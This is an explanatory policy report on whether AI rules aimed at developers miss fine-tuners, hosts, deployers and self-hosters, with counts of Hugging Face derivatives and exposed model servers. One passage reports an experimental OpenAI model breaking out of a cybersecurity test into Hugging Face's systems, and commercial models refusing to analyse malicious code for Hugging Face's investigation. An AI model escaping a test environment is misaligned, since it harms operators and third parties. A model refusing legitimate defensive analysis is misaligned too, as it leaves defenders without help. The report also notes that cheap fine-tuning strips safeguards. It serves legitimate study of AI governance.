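# Fine-tuners, deployers and open-weight users under AI rules aimed at developers

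## The many actors after the developer, and the objection to overseeing only developers

Most rules for advanced AI apply to developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the strongest general-purpose models from scratch. Far more people and firms handle a model after it leaves its developer. They retrain it for a special purpose, run it on rented machines, build it into a product, or use it at work. Critics object that rules for developers miss these other actors, and that much of the danger may come from them. Whether the critics are right is mostly an empirical question.

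### From developer to user

An AI model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), making a specialized model usually takes two rounds of training. Pretraining builds a general model from broad data. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on data from one field, typically at a different company.

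Kimi K3 is a useful example because named companies fill most of the roles. Moonshot, a Chinese company, developed the model and released it in July 2026. It is an open-weight model, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) defines as one whose developer releases the weights publicly, so that anyone can download and modify it. People usually download these models from a model hub, a website where people publish and download models, such as Hugging Face, the best known.

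A modifier is anyone who changes a model that someone else built. Cursor, a SpaceX-owned maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). That makes Composer 2 a derivative model. Moonshot does similar work on its own products. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, as Kimi K3 with further training. The two jobs are much alike technically, but a law that attaches duties to whoever trained the original model may treat them quite differently.

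Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights, and few organisations own computers that could run a model that large. Hosts run models on their own machines and sell access to them. For example, Fireworks AI offers Kimi K3 to customers of Microsoft's cloud, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). A deployer puts a model to use in a product, service or workplace. Posit, which makes data analysis software, became a deployer when it added Kimi K3 to its own assistant. Its announcement (Posit, 2026) also promised not to store customers' conversations unless they opted in. The last actor is the user, perhaps an analyst with a question about a spreadsheet, who never needs to deal with Moonshot.

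A self-hosting user skips most of this by downloading a model and running it on a computer that they own or rent. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. The roles also overlap. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that Cursor is both a modifier and a deployer, and that it combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools.

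The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Many developers also sell fine-tuning this way, training the model on the customer's data without handing over the weights. The developer can then refuse a request, close an account, or tighten a safeguard (any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm) when a new risk appears. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are published. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the safeguards inside them and need not install any others.

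A developer can release the same model both ways. Alibaba publishes weights for its Qwen models and also charges customers to run them on its own cloud. Oversight therefore depends on where each copy of a model runs, because Alibaba can police the copies on its own servers but has no control over copies on anyone else's.

### The objection, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the objection to developer-focused oversight runs as follows.

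1. The long tail of modifiers, hosts, deployers and self-hosting users is large.
2. Its members can make a model more capable, or strip out its safeguards.
3. Rules on developers do not bind them.
4. So rules on developers leave much of the risk untouched.

Chinese open-weight models have made a version of this argument topical. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall wrote in September 2026 that the spread of these models exposes the limits of any approach that relies on developers keeping control of their technology.

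Nobody seriously disputes that many people and companies modify or deploy models after the developer releases them. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models alone.

Experiments have tested how much the actors after the developer can change a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), the main study of the subject, calls those who modify models "downstream developers". It cites research in which cheap fine-tuning undid a model's safety training and left its abilities largely intact. It also cites measurements of techniques applied after a model's original training. Most of them improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model) would have done, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original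 training. Modifiers can also work without changing the model's weights. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, places much of the danger in the "harness", the surrounding software that lets a model open files, run code and act by itself.

Whether rules for developers also bind the actors who come after them is partly a legal question that lawyers can answer by reading statutes. Voluntary agreements are weak here because, as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes, an agreement among the leading laboratories does not bind any other developer. Even official reviews can leave out some developers' models. According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the Trump administration's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models from American companies. But a rule can constrain people it does not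 bind. If the law requires a developer to build a sturdy safeguard into the weights before publishing them, everyone downstream inherits that safeguard. How long it withstands attempts to remove it is again something to test.

The argument is weakest where it infers a large amount of risk from a large number of actors. Most derivative models may be harmless or unused, and a few services may account for most of the dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues themselves found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suspect that this is partly because a causal link is hard to prove, which is plausible, but "much of the risk" remains a guess because nobody has yet measured that share.

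### Why start with developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the classic statement of the case for developer-focused oversight. Published in the summer of 2023, a few months after GPT-4, it considered models that might soon help people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. It argued that regulating AI by the setting of its use, as many proposals of the time did with special rules for areas such as policing or power grids, would miss some of the worst risks. It gave two reasons: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without anyone having predicted them, and the people who exploit them may be criminals or hostile governments outside any regulated sector.

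The rest of the argument was about cost. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running a finished one cost very little, so many more people could afford to misuse a model than to create one. Anderljung and colleagues called this the proliferation problem, and Meta's LLaMA was a recent example. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers on application. Within a week, people had posted them on public websites. A regulator who wants to act before the weights spread has to act on the developer, before release.

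There are also few developers to watch. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, expected the rules to fall on a "handful of well-resourced companies" and to place little or no burden on other developers. This is attractive if regulators are short of staff and expertise, as nearly everyone in this debate believes.

Like the objection, the 2023 paper starts from the fact that the many actors after the developer are hard to govern. It calls for early control of developers for that reason, and also for oversight to continue through deployment and later modification. People tend to leave out this second part when they summarise the proposal.

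*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that overseeing only developers worked while larger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities. Regulators could follow the scarce chips and electricity to the companies doing those runs, and could leave users alone. When Caputo wrote, there were reports that returns from pretraining were slowing and that companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model uses more computation on each question. If new abilities come increasingly from such sources, more companies may reach the frontier by more routes, and overseeing a short list of developers would no longer be enough.

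A more recent defence, *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), posted under a pseudonym on the forum LessWrong, argues that the most urgent risk is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. It argues that present open-weight models cannot do that, and that firms outside the frontier lack the computing power to make them do it. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. Hedlin, worried mainly about misuse, cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months. The two positions are less opposed than they look because they address different risks. Fear of an accident inside a leading laboratory is a good reason to put developers first, but anyone who fears attackers using models only months behind the best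 has to care about the many actors after the developer.

Hall recounts an incident that fits the case for overseeing developers rather well. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. The danger came from a developer's own test, so no rule for modifiers or deployers would have covered it. Hugging Face responded as a downstream user of other companies' models. It first tried to investigate with American commercial models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

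### Models, uses or companies

Even if regulation should start near the developer, lawmakers still have to choose what triggers a rule. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, compares three triggers: a property of the model, how the model is used, or a property of the company that develops it.

Their example of a model trigger is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a minimum compute cost of $100 million. OpenAI's o1-mini, which appeared at about the same time, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold for operations also covers more and more ordinary models.

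Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use trigger is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill. It would have required developers, distributors and business users (except small businesses) to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, banking, health care and similar things. Ball and Ramakrishnan read its definition of a decision as so broad that a firm might need an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since the platform's algorithm picks who sees the advertisement. Their deeper complaint is that users cannot find or fix faults that training has put into a model, such as deceptiveness.

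They prefer to regulate companies as entities, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. Their sample wording covers a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Regulators could then look at the whole firm, including how it protects its algorithms from theft and whether it would detect sabotage by an employee. They think courts could handle a company that split itself up to avoid the threshold, because other fields of law already have doctrines for that kind of evasion.

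This does little to answer the objection, and the authors nearly say so. A billion-dollar threshold deliberately excludes the long tail. They concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, entity rules would still be needed but might no longer be adequate, and that they "do not have any very good answer" for the remaining risks. They suggest spending heavily to harden critical infrastructure, and warn that limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty. Of the triggers they compare, only one based on use covers the long tail directly, and it does so by covering almost everyone.

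### Three options for modifiers

Williams and colleagues assume that rules on developers are coming and ask what, if anything, to add for the people who modify the models.

Lawmakers could put duties directly on modifiers. Williams and colleagues list five: registering, updating documentation, testing the modified model, replacing any safeguards the modification damaged, and reporting incidents. A regulator would then know who the modifiers are and could act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. But compliance costs weigh most on small firms, and some would leave the market or quietly ignore the law. Many modifiers also know too little about the underlying model to notice what they have broken. Williams and colleagues would therefore cover only some modifiers, and they sketch a test for deciding which.

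The law could instead make developers responsible for making modification safer. It might require them to test how far fine-tuning could change a model before release, vet customers who want to fine-tune it, monitor the fine-tuning done on their servers and cut off abusers. Several developers already do some of this. This approach keeps the list of regulated companies short, but many of these duties are impractical once anyone can download the weights. A developer barred from training on certain data could also set up a subsidiary to fine-tune on it, and a nervous developer could forbid all modification, blocking useful work along with the harmful.

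Governments could instead pass no new rules for modification and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, the law under which people sue for harm. Tort law can deal with risks that no legislator foresaw, but it acts only after someone has suffered, and a claimant would struggle to prove carelessness when only the defendant understands the system. Guidance is quick to issue. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), for example, advises modifiers to test safety again after any fine-tuning, however minor it seems, and to record what they changed. Careful firms will follow this advice, but nobody can enforce it against the rest.

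The study proposes guidance now, a duty on developers to consider modification whenever developer rules arrive, and narrow duties on modifiers later if harm from modified models turns up. That order seems sensible given how little anyone knows about the harm. But the study leaves out much of the chain after the developer. It excludes people who use a model without modifying it, such as a fraudster who downloads one, and leaves hubs and hosts to further research. Aviation regulators certify airlines and repair stations as well as manufacturers, which suggests that law can reach further down a chain than the study proposes.

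### A simple accounting

A little arithmetic helps to separate the size of the gap from the value of the rules. Let H be the risk that comes through services that developers run themselves, and L the risk that comes through all other copies of models. Let a and b be the shares of H and L that developer rules remove. Then

Remaining risk = (1 − a)H + (1 − b)L

Suppose the risk from services (H) is 80 and the risk from other copies (L) is 20, and the rules remove 90 per cent of H but only 10 per cent of L. The remaining risk is 8 + 18 = 26. These numbers and the variations below are invented, and only illustrate the pattern.

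| Case | From developer-run services | From other copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Developer rules (a = 0.9, b = 0.1) | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Same, with services made perfectly safe (a = 1) | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Same, with half the risk from other copies removed (b = 0.5) | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Same, with a quarter of the blocked risk moving to other copies | 8 | 36 | 44 |

In the basic case, developer rules cut the total by nearly three quarters, but 18 of the remaining 26 units are in the tail. A supporter and a critic of the rules can therefore both be right about the facts and still disagree about the next step. Perfecting the services would save only the other 8 units, while the other copies offer the same saving and 10 units beyond it.

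In the last row, H and L are no longer assumed to be fixed. If a service refuses to help with an attack, some attackers will give up and others will download a model. Here the rules block 72 units of risk from services, but a quarter of that, 18 units, reappears through copies the rules don't affect. The total rises to 44, still far below 100.

The tail in this sum leaves out some of the actors who come after the developer. A deployer that builds on a developer's API, for example, counts under H because the developer can still cut off its access. The starting split affects the result more than anything else in the formula. With H at 20 and L at 80, the same rules at the same strength leave 74 units out of 100.

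## Counting modified models and the people who make them

Most of the public evidence on how many people modify models comes from Hugging Face. Its *Models* page showed a count of 3,192,960 on 28 October 2026, which included original models, modified ones, near-duplicates and abandoned experiments. Researchers who want to count only the modified models have to decide what qualifies as a modification, and the hub's records leave much of that decision to them. For example, 2026 counts of derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family range from about 113,000 to more than 300,000.

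### Hub records and family trees

Every model on the hub sits in a repository, a folder of files with its own web page. Hugging Face keeps a structured record for each one, with the uploader's account name, the creation date, the number of downloads and a list of tags. One tag names the base model, which is the model the uploader modified, and usually the method, such as fine-tuning or compression. Counting derivatives mostly means collecting these records and following the base-model tags.

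Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg did this for all 1.86 million models then public on the hub in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They fetched the records in batches of up to 1,000, then separately requested each model card, the document in which an uploader describes a model's purpose, performance and risks. Without the cards, the dataset came to about 500 megabytes, small enough to fit on a laptop. A regulator could repeat this every month at little cost.

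Linking each model to its parent turns the tags into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded derivatives. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model: five fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies. Two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own, which extended the tree to five generations. Most of the people in this tree were working on a model that someone outside IBM had already changed.

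Laufer and colleagues also measured how similar related models are by comparing the words in their records, giving rare words more weight. Models from one family were more alike than random pairs. Siblings were more alike than parent and child, which suggests that modifiers tend to make the same kinds of change. Licences drifted from restrictive towards permissive, sometimes against the parent's terms. Model cards grew shorter and relied more on templates, which makes it harder to learn from them what a modifier did. But the analysis compares descriptions of models, and two models with nearly identical records may behave quite differently.

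The tags are only as accurate as what uploaders enter, so Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, paid trained annotators $25 an hour to check the most popular models. Their sample was the 200 most downloaded models in each of the 265 weeks from June 2020 to August 2025. Popular models stay on such a list for many weeks, so the sample contained only 2,875 distinct models, which together drew 49.6 per cent of all downloads. The annotators recorded each model's parent, training method, size and data sources, which the hub's records often lack. The researchers reviewed the work regularly to keep its accuracy above 90 per cent. Doing this for 3 million models would cost too much, so a census of the whole hub has to rely on the tags.

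### What to count as a derivative

Compressed copies are the biggest source of disagreement. Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine, usually without adding any new ability. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 leading open language models, excludes copies that uploaders have only repackaged to run on personal computers, because these would inflate the number of fine-tunes. Excluding them is right for estimating how many people retrain models, but an estimate of how many people could run a dangerous model should include them, since compression lets large models run on smaller computers.

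Adapters are easier to place. An adapter is a file of changes that a user loads on top of the base model. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to each grid of them:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1 per cent as many. A file this small can still change the model's behaviour a good deal, so a census of modifications should include it.

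A merge blends the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Because it has more than one parent, adding up each parent's descendants counts it more than once. Laufer and colleagues excluded merges when they measured family resemblance, so that each model had a single line of descent.

The count also depends on which derivatives a researcher includes and how far down the model tree they go. Granite 3.1 has five derivatives if they count only direct fine-tunes, 18 if they add direct compressed copies, and 146 if they follow the tree to its end.

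Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by the technology analysis firm Constellation Research, ranks Alibaba's Qwen as the largest source of derivative models, followed by Google and Unsloth. Unsloth is an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune builds of other developers' models, including many Qwen models. Someone who fine-tunes one of these Qwen builds may well name Unsloth's copy as the parent model. Whether the result counts as a Qwen derivative then depends on whether the person counting also checks which model Unsloth's copy was built from.

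Another common filter is a minimum level of use. Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and its parent is on their list of leading models. Some spam still got through, and they blame it for most of an odd spike in June 2024.

### The totals and how fast they grow

Hugging Face published three reports about its model hub in 2026. In the spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million models and more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives. In the summer report, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and Google's models had 82,506. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Reynolds (2026) published the third report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, on 30 November. A Chinese news account of it, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), gives its counts as more than 3 million public models and more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives.

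| Source of the count | What it includes | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | Derivatives of the Qwen family | over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | Every model with a Qwen tag | over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, summer 2026 | Derivatives of Qwen-based models | 151,448 |
| Hugging Face, November 2026 | Models built on Qwen | over 170,000 |
| Alibaba | Its own claim | over 300,000 |

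The summer report also gave a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year. At that pace, growing from 113,000 to 151,448 would take a little over six months, so the figure in the spring report probably dates from around January. Another four months at the same pace would bring the total to roughly 175,000 by the end of November, which fits the latest report. Growth looks steady, at around 70,000 derivatives a year.

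Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 is about double the hub's own tally. A broader definition could explain much of the gap. In the spring, Hugging Face's count rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included everything with a Qwen tag. Alibaba may also be counting models on other platforms. Lambert and Brand note that meaningful traffic goes through alternatives such as ModelScope, a Chinese hub that Alibaba runs. Alibaba hasn't published its method, so nobody outside the company can say which explanation is right, and the hub's figure is safer to use.

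The hub is growing faster than any one family. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the summer report, says the number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in seven months, or about 2,500 a day. The counter in late October suggests that this pace held through the autumn. The November report's figure of about 2 million new repositories in ten months is not comparable, because repositories also hold datasets and small applications called Spaces.

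Shares depend even more on definitions than totals do. Qwen derivatives made up roughly 8 per cent of the models added to the hub in early 2026, at about 200 a day. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen accounted for 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1 per cent in January 2024, while Meta's share fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent. The two Qwen figures differ because Lambert and Brand count only derivatives of leading language models, after filtering, whereas the hub's daily total includes image models, speech models, small classifiers and many uploads that name no parent.

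The summer figures for Qwen, Google and Meta add up to about 292,000 derivatives, a tenth of the models then on the hub. The number of declared derivatives across all families must be higher, but a headline of "3 million models" gives a poor idea of how many people are modifying advanced ones.

### Who the modifiers are

All these totals count repositories, not the people who make them. One modifier may upload the same fine-tune in six sizes, while another may keep dozens of unrelated models in a single repository. Repositories named "misc" and "fav_models", for example, each drew about 0.9 per cent of downloads in one of Longpre and colleagues' rankings. Since every record includes the uploader's account, a researcher can get closer to a count of modifiers by grouping derivatives by account. But a company may have several accounts, and many people may share one.

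The number of accounts is also a less reliable measure of how many people modify models than it used to be. According to 凤凰网, about one in seven new repositories on the hub in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. An agent can upload a new variant every hour if its owner lets it. Williams and colleagues considered rules that would require each modifier to register. Such rules would have to specify whether the duty falls on the agent's owner. A regulator tracking upload counts could also easily mistake one agent's uploads for the work of many people.

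Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, but many of them never upload anything, so this is only a loose upper limit on the number of people who modify models. Downloads give a better idea of which modifiers matter. Hugging Face reports that the share of downloads going to models from independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17 per cent before 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70 per cent to 37 per cent. Many of these independents compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models. Longpre and colleagues describe them as a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users. The largest, the account lmstudio-community, received 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek, the most downloaded developer in that ranking.

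The long tail of modifiers includes some very large companies as well as hobbyists. Nvidia and AMD, which make AI chips, each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, according to 华尔街见闻. Much of this work adapted models to run well on the companies' own chips. In the same period, most American open models with more than 100 billion weights were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones. The chip makers would be easy to find and could comply with almost any rule a legislature might write for modifiers.

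### Where the downloads go

The summer 2026 report found that about 1.5 per cent of model repositories drew 99.2 per cent of downloads, while 85.6 per cent of models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. The hub had 2.96 million models, so those shares amount to about 44,000 and 2.5 million.

Earlier studies found the same pattern with different numbers. Longpre and colleagues excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million models, accounting for 97.6 per cent of all downloads. By their count, a little over half the models on the hub fell below the 200-download line, rather than 85.6 per cent. Many new, unused uploads could raise that share, but they could not reduce the number of models above the line, since a model's lifetime downloads never go down. Yet the summer figures imply only about 426,000 such models, half as many as a year earlier.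 Unless uploaders deleted hundreds of thousands of models with at least 200 downloads, the two teams must have counted downloads differently.

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day. Lambert and Brand counted every request for a model's files, including repeated ones from the same program, and removed abnormal spikes from the older data. The spring report attributes 49.6 per cent of downloads to the top 200 models, but this seems to be a mistake. Longpre and colleagues give that share for a group of 2,875 models, which they compiled by taking the top 200 from each week.

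Even with these discrepancies, the concentration of downloads helps anyone with limited staff. An agency could cover about half of all downloads by reading the model cards of a few thousand popular models, as Longpre's annotators did. Automatic checks could cover tens of thousands more models. The list would need frequent updates because, according to Hugging Face, interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

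Monitoring popular models makes sense for accidental harm. If a widely used intermediary accidentally damages a safeguard while compressing a model, everyone who downloads that copy gets the damaged version. Popularity is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because one copy may be enough for someone who intends harm, and that person can share it without using the hub again.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated software tests download the same small models repeatedly, which inflates the count. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose tests keep downloading an old model that hardly anyone uses. To limit this effect, some of their rankings count only downloads from a model's first year. Downloads can also understate use. Lambert and Brand point out that when a company stores a large model on its own machines and serves it to a million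 customers, this may appear as a single download.

Download counts also favour small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 per cent of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻. Larger models are generally more capable, and so more likely to give serious help to an attacker. At the time of Laufer and colleagues' study, the most downloaded model on the hub was a small classifier that detects explicit images. A watch list ranked by downloads would begin with tools of that kind. A better list would weight downloads by each model's capabilities and include any derivative whose uploader advertises that its safeguards have been removed, however few people have downloaded it.

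A download of a fine-tuned Qwen model can also be attributed either to the person who fine-tuned it or to Alibaba, which made the original. Longpre and colleagues regard both methods as valid and attribute downloads to the original developer in some of their analyses. For oversight, attributing downloads to the fine-tuner shows who last had a chance to test the model, while attributing them to Alibaba shows how many people a change to the original would have reached.

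### What the hub does not show

A count of derivatives on Hugging Face misses any whose uploader doesn't name the base model. Uploaders normally name it in the header of the model card, but Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models, about 610,000, had no card. Many of these are probably tests or original work, but some are certainly derivatives. Uploaders can also name the wrong base model, by mistake or to attract attention. Those who have changed the licence in a way the base model's terms forbid have a motive not to name it.

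Private work is a bigger gap in the census. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records has no reason to publish the result, and neither does a company like Cursor, which earns its money from a product rather than from weights. Such a model may have far more users than most of the 170,000 published Qwen derivatives. Because the census counts only published models, it may miss the ones with the heaviest commercial use. There is no public count of private fine-tunes, so any estimate of the total number of modifiers has to mark that part as unknown.

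Customers of fine-tuning services are another group. Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines, lets customers fine-tune models over the internet, all of them open-weight. Closed developers also sell fine-tuning. The modified models need not appear on the hub, but the company running the service knows who its customers are and what data they sent, so a regulator with the power to ask could get a better count from it than from any public hub. Customers who rent bare machines and do the training themselves are the hardest to count.

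### Working out parentage from the weights

If the records are missing or false, the weights themselves hold evidence. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only a little, while two developers who train separately end up with unrelated numbers. The simplest test treats each model as a long list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists, relative to their size:

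d(A, B) = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

For two unrelated models of similar size, with weights scattered around zero, d is close to the square root of 2, about 1.41. If fine-tuning has shifted each weight by 1 per cent of its typical size, d is about 0.01, so the two cases are hard to confuse. The pattern of differences between the weights can also show how the model was modified. When someone has merged an adapter into a model, the difference from the parent still has the simple structure of BA. A compressed copy should match the result of rounding the suspected parent's weights.

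Distance alone does not show which of two models is the parent, because d is small in both directions. The upload date is one clue, although people sometimes upload an old model late. The shape of the family is another. If two people fine-tune the same parent by equal amounts in unrelated directions, their models end up about 1.41 times as far from each other as from the parent, so the model in the middle of a cluster is probably the ancestor. Laufer and colleagues also cite a finding by Sclocchi and colleagues that models with larger weights tend to sit higher in the tree, though this does not prove which model is the parent in any single case.

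All of this assumes that both sets of weights are available and that their layouts match. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units, together with their connections, without changing any of its answers. This greatly increases the simple distance, so an investigator has to match up the units before comparing. Long retraining moves the weights further and makes the relationship harder to detect. The test can't detect a model trained only on another model's answers, because it inherits none of the weights. Such a model also falls outside the usual definition of a derivative, even if it has picked up most of the other model's abilities. When a company offers a model only through an API, outsiders can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent, but two unrelated models with similar training data may also give similar answers.

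Even a very accurate test would make many mistakes in a search of the whole hub. Its 3.19 million models form about 5.1 trillion pairs, so a test that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million would produce around 5 million false links, more than there are models. Sorting the models by size and layout first would greatly reduce the number of comparisons, but a high score on a few hundred test pairs is still weak evidence of how well a method would work as a census. An investigator who suspects one particular model needs to compare it with only a few dozen well-known parents, and can check any match by hand.

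## Counting the companies and computers that run open models

Weights have no effect until a computer loads them, so a regulator who has counted the modified models still needs to know who runs them and where. Three groups run open models: commercial hosts, organisations that self-host on servers they rent or own, and individuals who self-host on personal machines. Public data on commercial hosts is fairly good, but counts of self-hosting organisations and individuals are only partial, and the best-known figures are easy to misread.

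### Commercial hosts

Most public figures on the companies that host open models come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers one connection to hundreds of models. If a customer asks for Kimi K3, OpenRouter passes the request to one of the companies hosting that model, choosing by price or speed. It also publishes each host's prices, reliability and share of traffic. It measures traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

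Willison (2026) found seven hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter on 27 July, the day Moonshot published the weights. OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for the model later showed 19 companies, few enough for an agency to telephone them all in a day. Some sell both a standard and a faster version, which makes 28 listings in all. The busiest listing carried 14.4 per cent of K3's tokens and the top five carried half, but the top 14 were needed to reach 90 per cent.

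The total number of hosts is less certain. OpenRouter's *Providers* directory for 2026 at one point listed 67, including developers of closed models such as Anthropic. It placed 37 of them in the United States and gave no country for 15. On 26 August, Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) listed 103 and found traffic at 82. One of the idle entries was called "FakeProvider", so these lists need cleaning before use. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a routing service in China that listed 29 hosts in the last quarter of 2025, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model. Some companies may sell through both OpenRouter and the Chinese service, and others use neither. A worldwide total somewhat above 100 seems reasonable.

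Traffic moves quickly between hosts. On 27 November, according to Vantage, DeepSeek handled 16.7 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and Tencent handled 12.5 per cent, down 34 percentage points in a week. A host called Wafer grew from 29 billion tokens a day in late August to 1.88 trillion in late November, so a list of major hosts drawn up in the summer would have left it out.

Lambert and Brand use OpenRouter data to see whose models people run. They found that Chinese models' share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter gave them only the ten most used open models for each month, so Meta's drop to zero in August 2025 means only that no Llama model made the top ten. The shares are also counted by developer. A token from a DeepSeek model counts for DeepSeek even if an American host produced it, so the figures can't show which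 hosts a regulator should visit.

The main weakness of all this data is that it covers little of the market. According to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, OpenRouter handles 1 to 2 per cent of the world's tokens. The figure is rough and the source is weak, but it gives a sound reason for a bias in the data. Customers of closed developers usually buy from them directly, so open models make up an unusually large share of OpenRouter's usage. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five most used models on the service were all Chinese and open-weight, but that ranking should not be taken to represent the whole market.

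Moonshot may have a better list of K3's larger hosts than any outsider. Willison quotes a licence term under which a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3. Even a complete list would not show that the hosts sell the same thing. Li and colleagues point out that hosts compress models differently, limit how much text a request may contain, and add their own safety measures, so testing K3 at one host does not test what the other 18 sell.

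### Organisations with their own servers

A company that runs an open-weight model for its own staff sends nothing through a routing service. Researchers have tried to count such companies with surveys and internet scans.

Surveys mostly measure whether people use open models, not where the models run. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which draws on a developer survey by the research firm SlashData, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 50 per cent used both open and closed ones. The 79 per cent includes both developers who pay a host for DeepSeek's answers and those who keep the weights on their own servers. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and developers most often named computing costs as an obstacle. So the number of firms running an open model in production is well below the number that have tried one. Asking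 each firm where its weights are stored could make the count much more accurate.

Internet scans count actual machines, and most look for Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own computer. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. But many online tutorials include a step that opens it to other machines, as do the standard instructions for its version on Docker, a system for packaging software. Ollama has no built-in password check, so without a firewall, anyone on the internet can then use the model.

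Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned for these open servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They tried every public address in IPv4, the older and more common internet address system, on the port (a numbered network channel) that Ollama normally uses. When a server answered, they asked for its list of models and its software version, and sent no prompts. Over the year they found 152,137 addresses in 157 countries and regions. About 13,000 were live on a typical day. The daily count peaked at 16,821 in April 2025 and was 16,059 on the last day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. A rented machine may get a new address when its owner restarts it, so the yearly total probably counts some machines several times.

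This explains the most widely quoted figure, 175,000 exposed servers, which comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys published in January 2026. The researchers saw 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days, but 36 per cent of them only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Both studies therefore suggest that the number of exposed servers at any one time is in the low tens of thousands.

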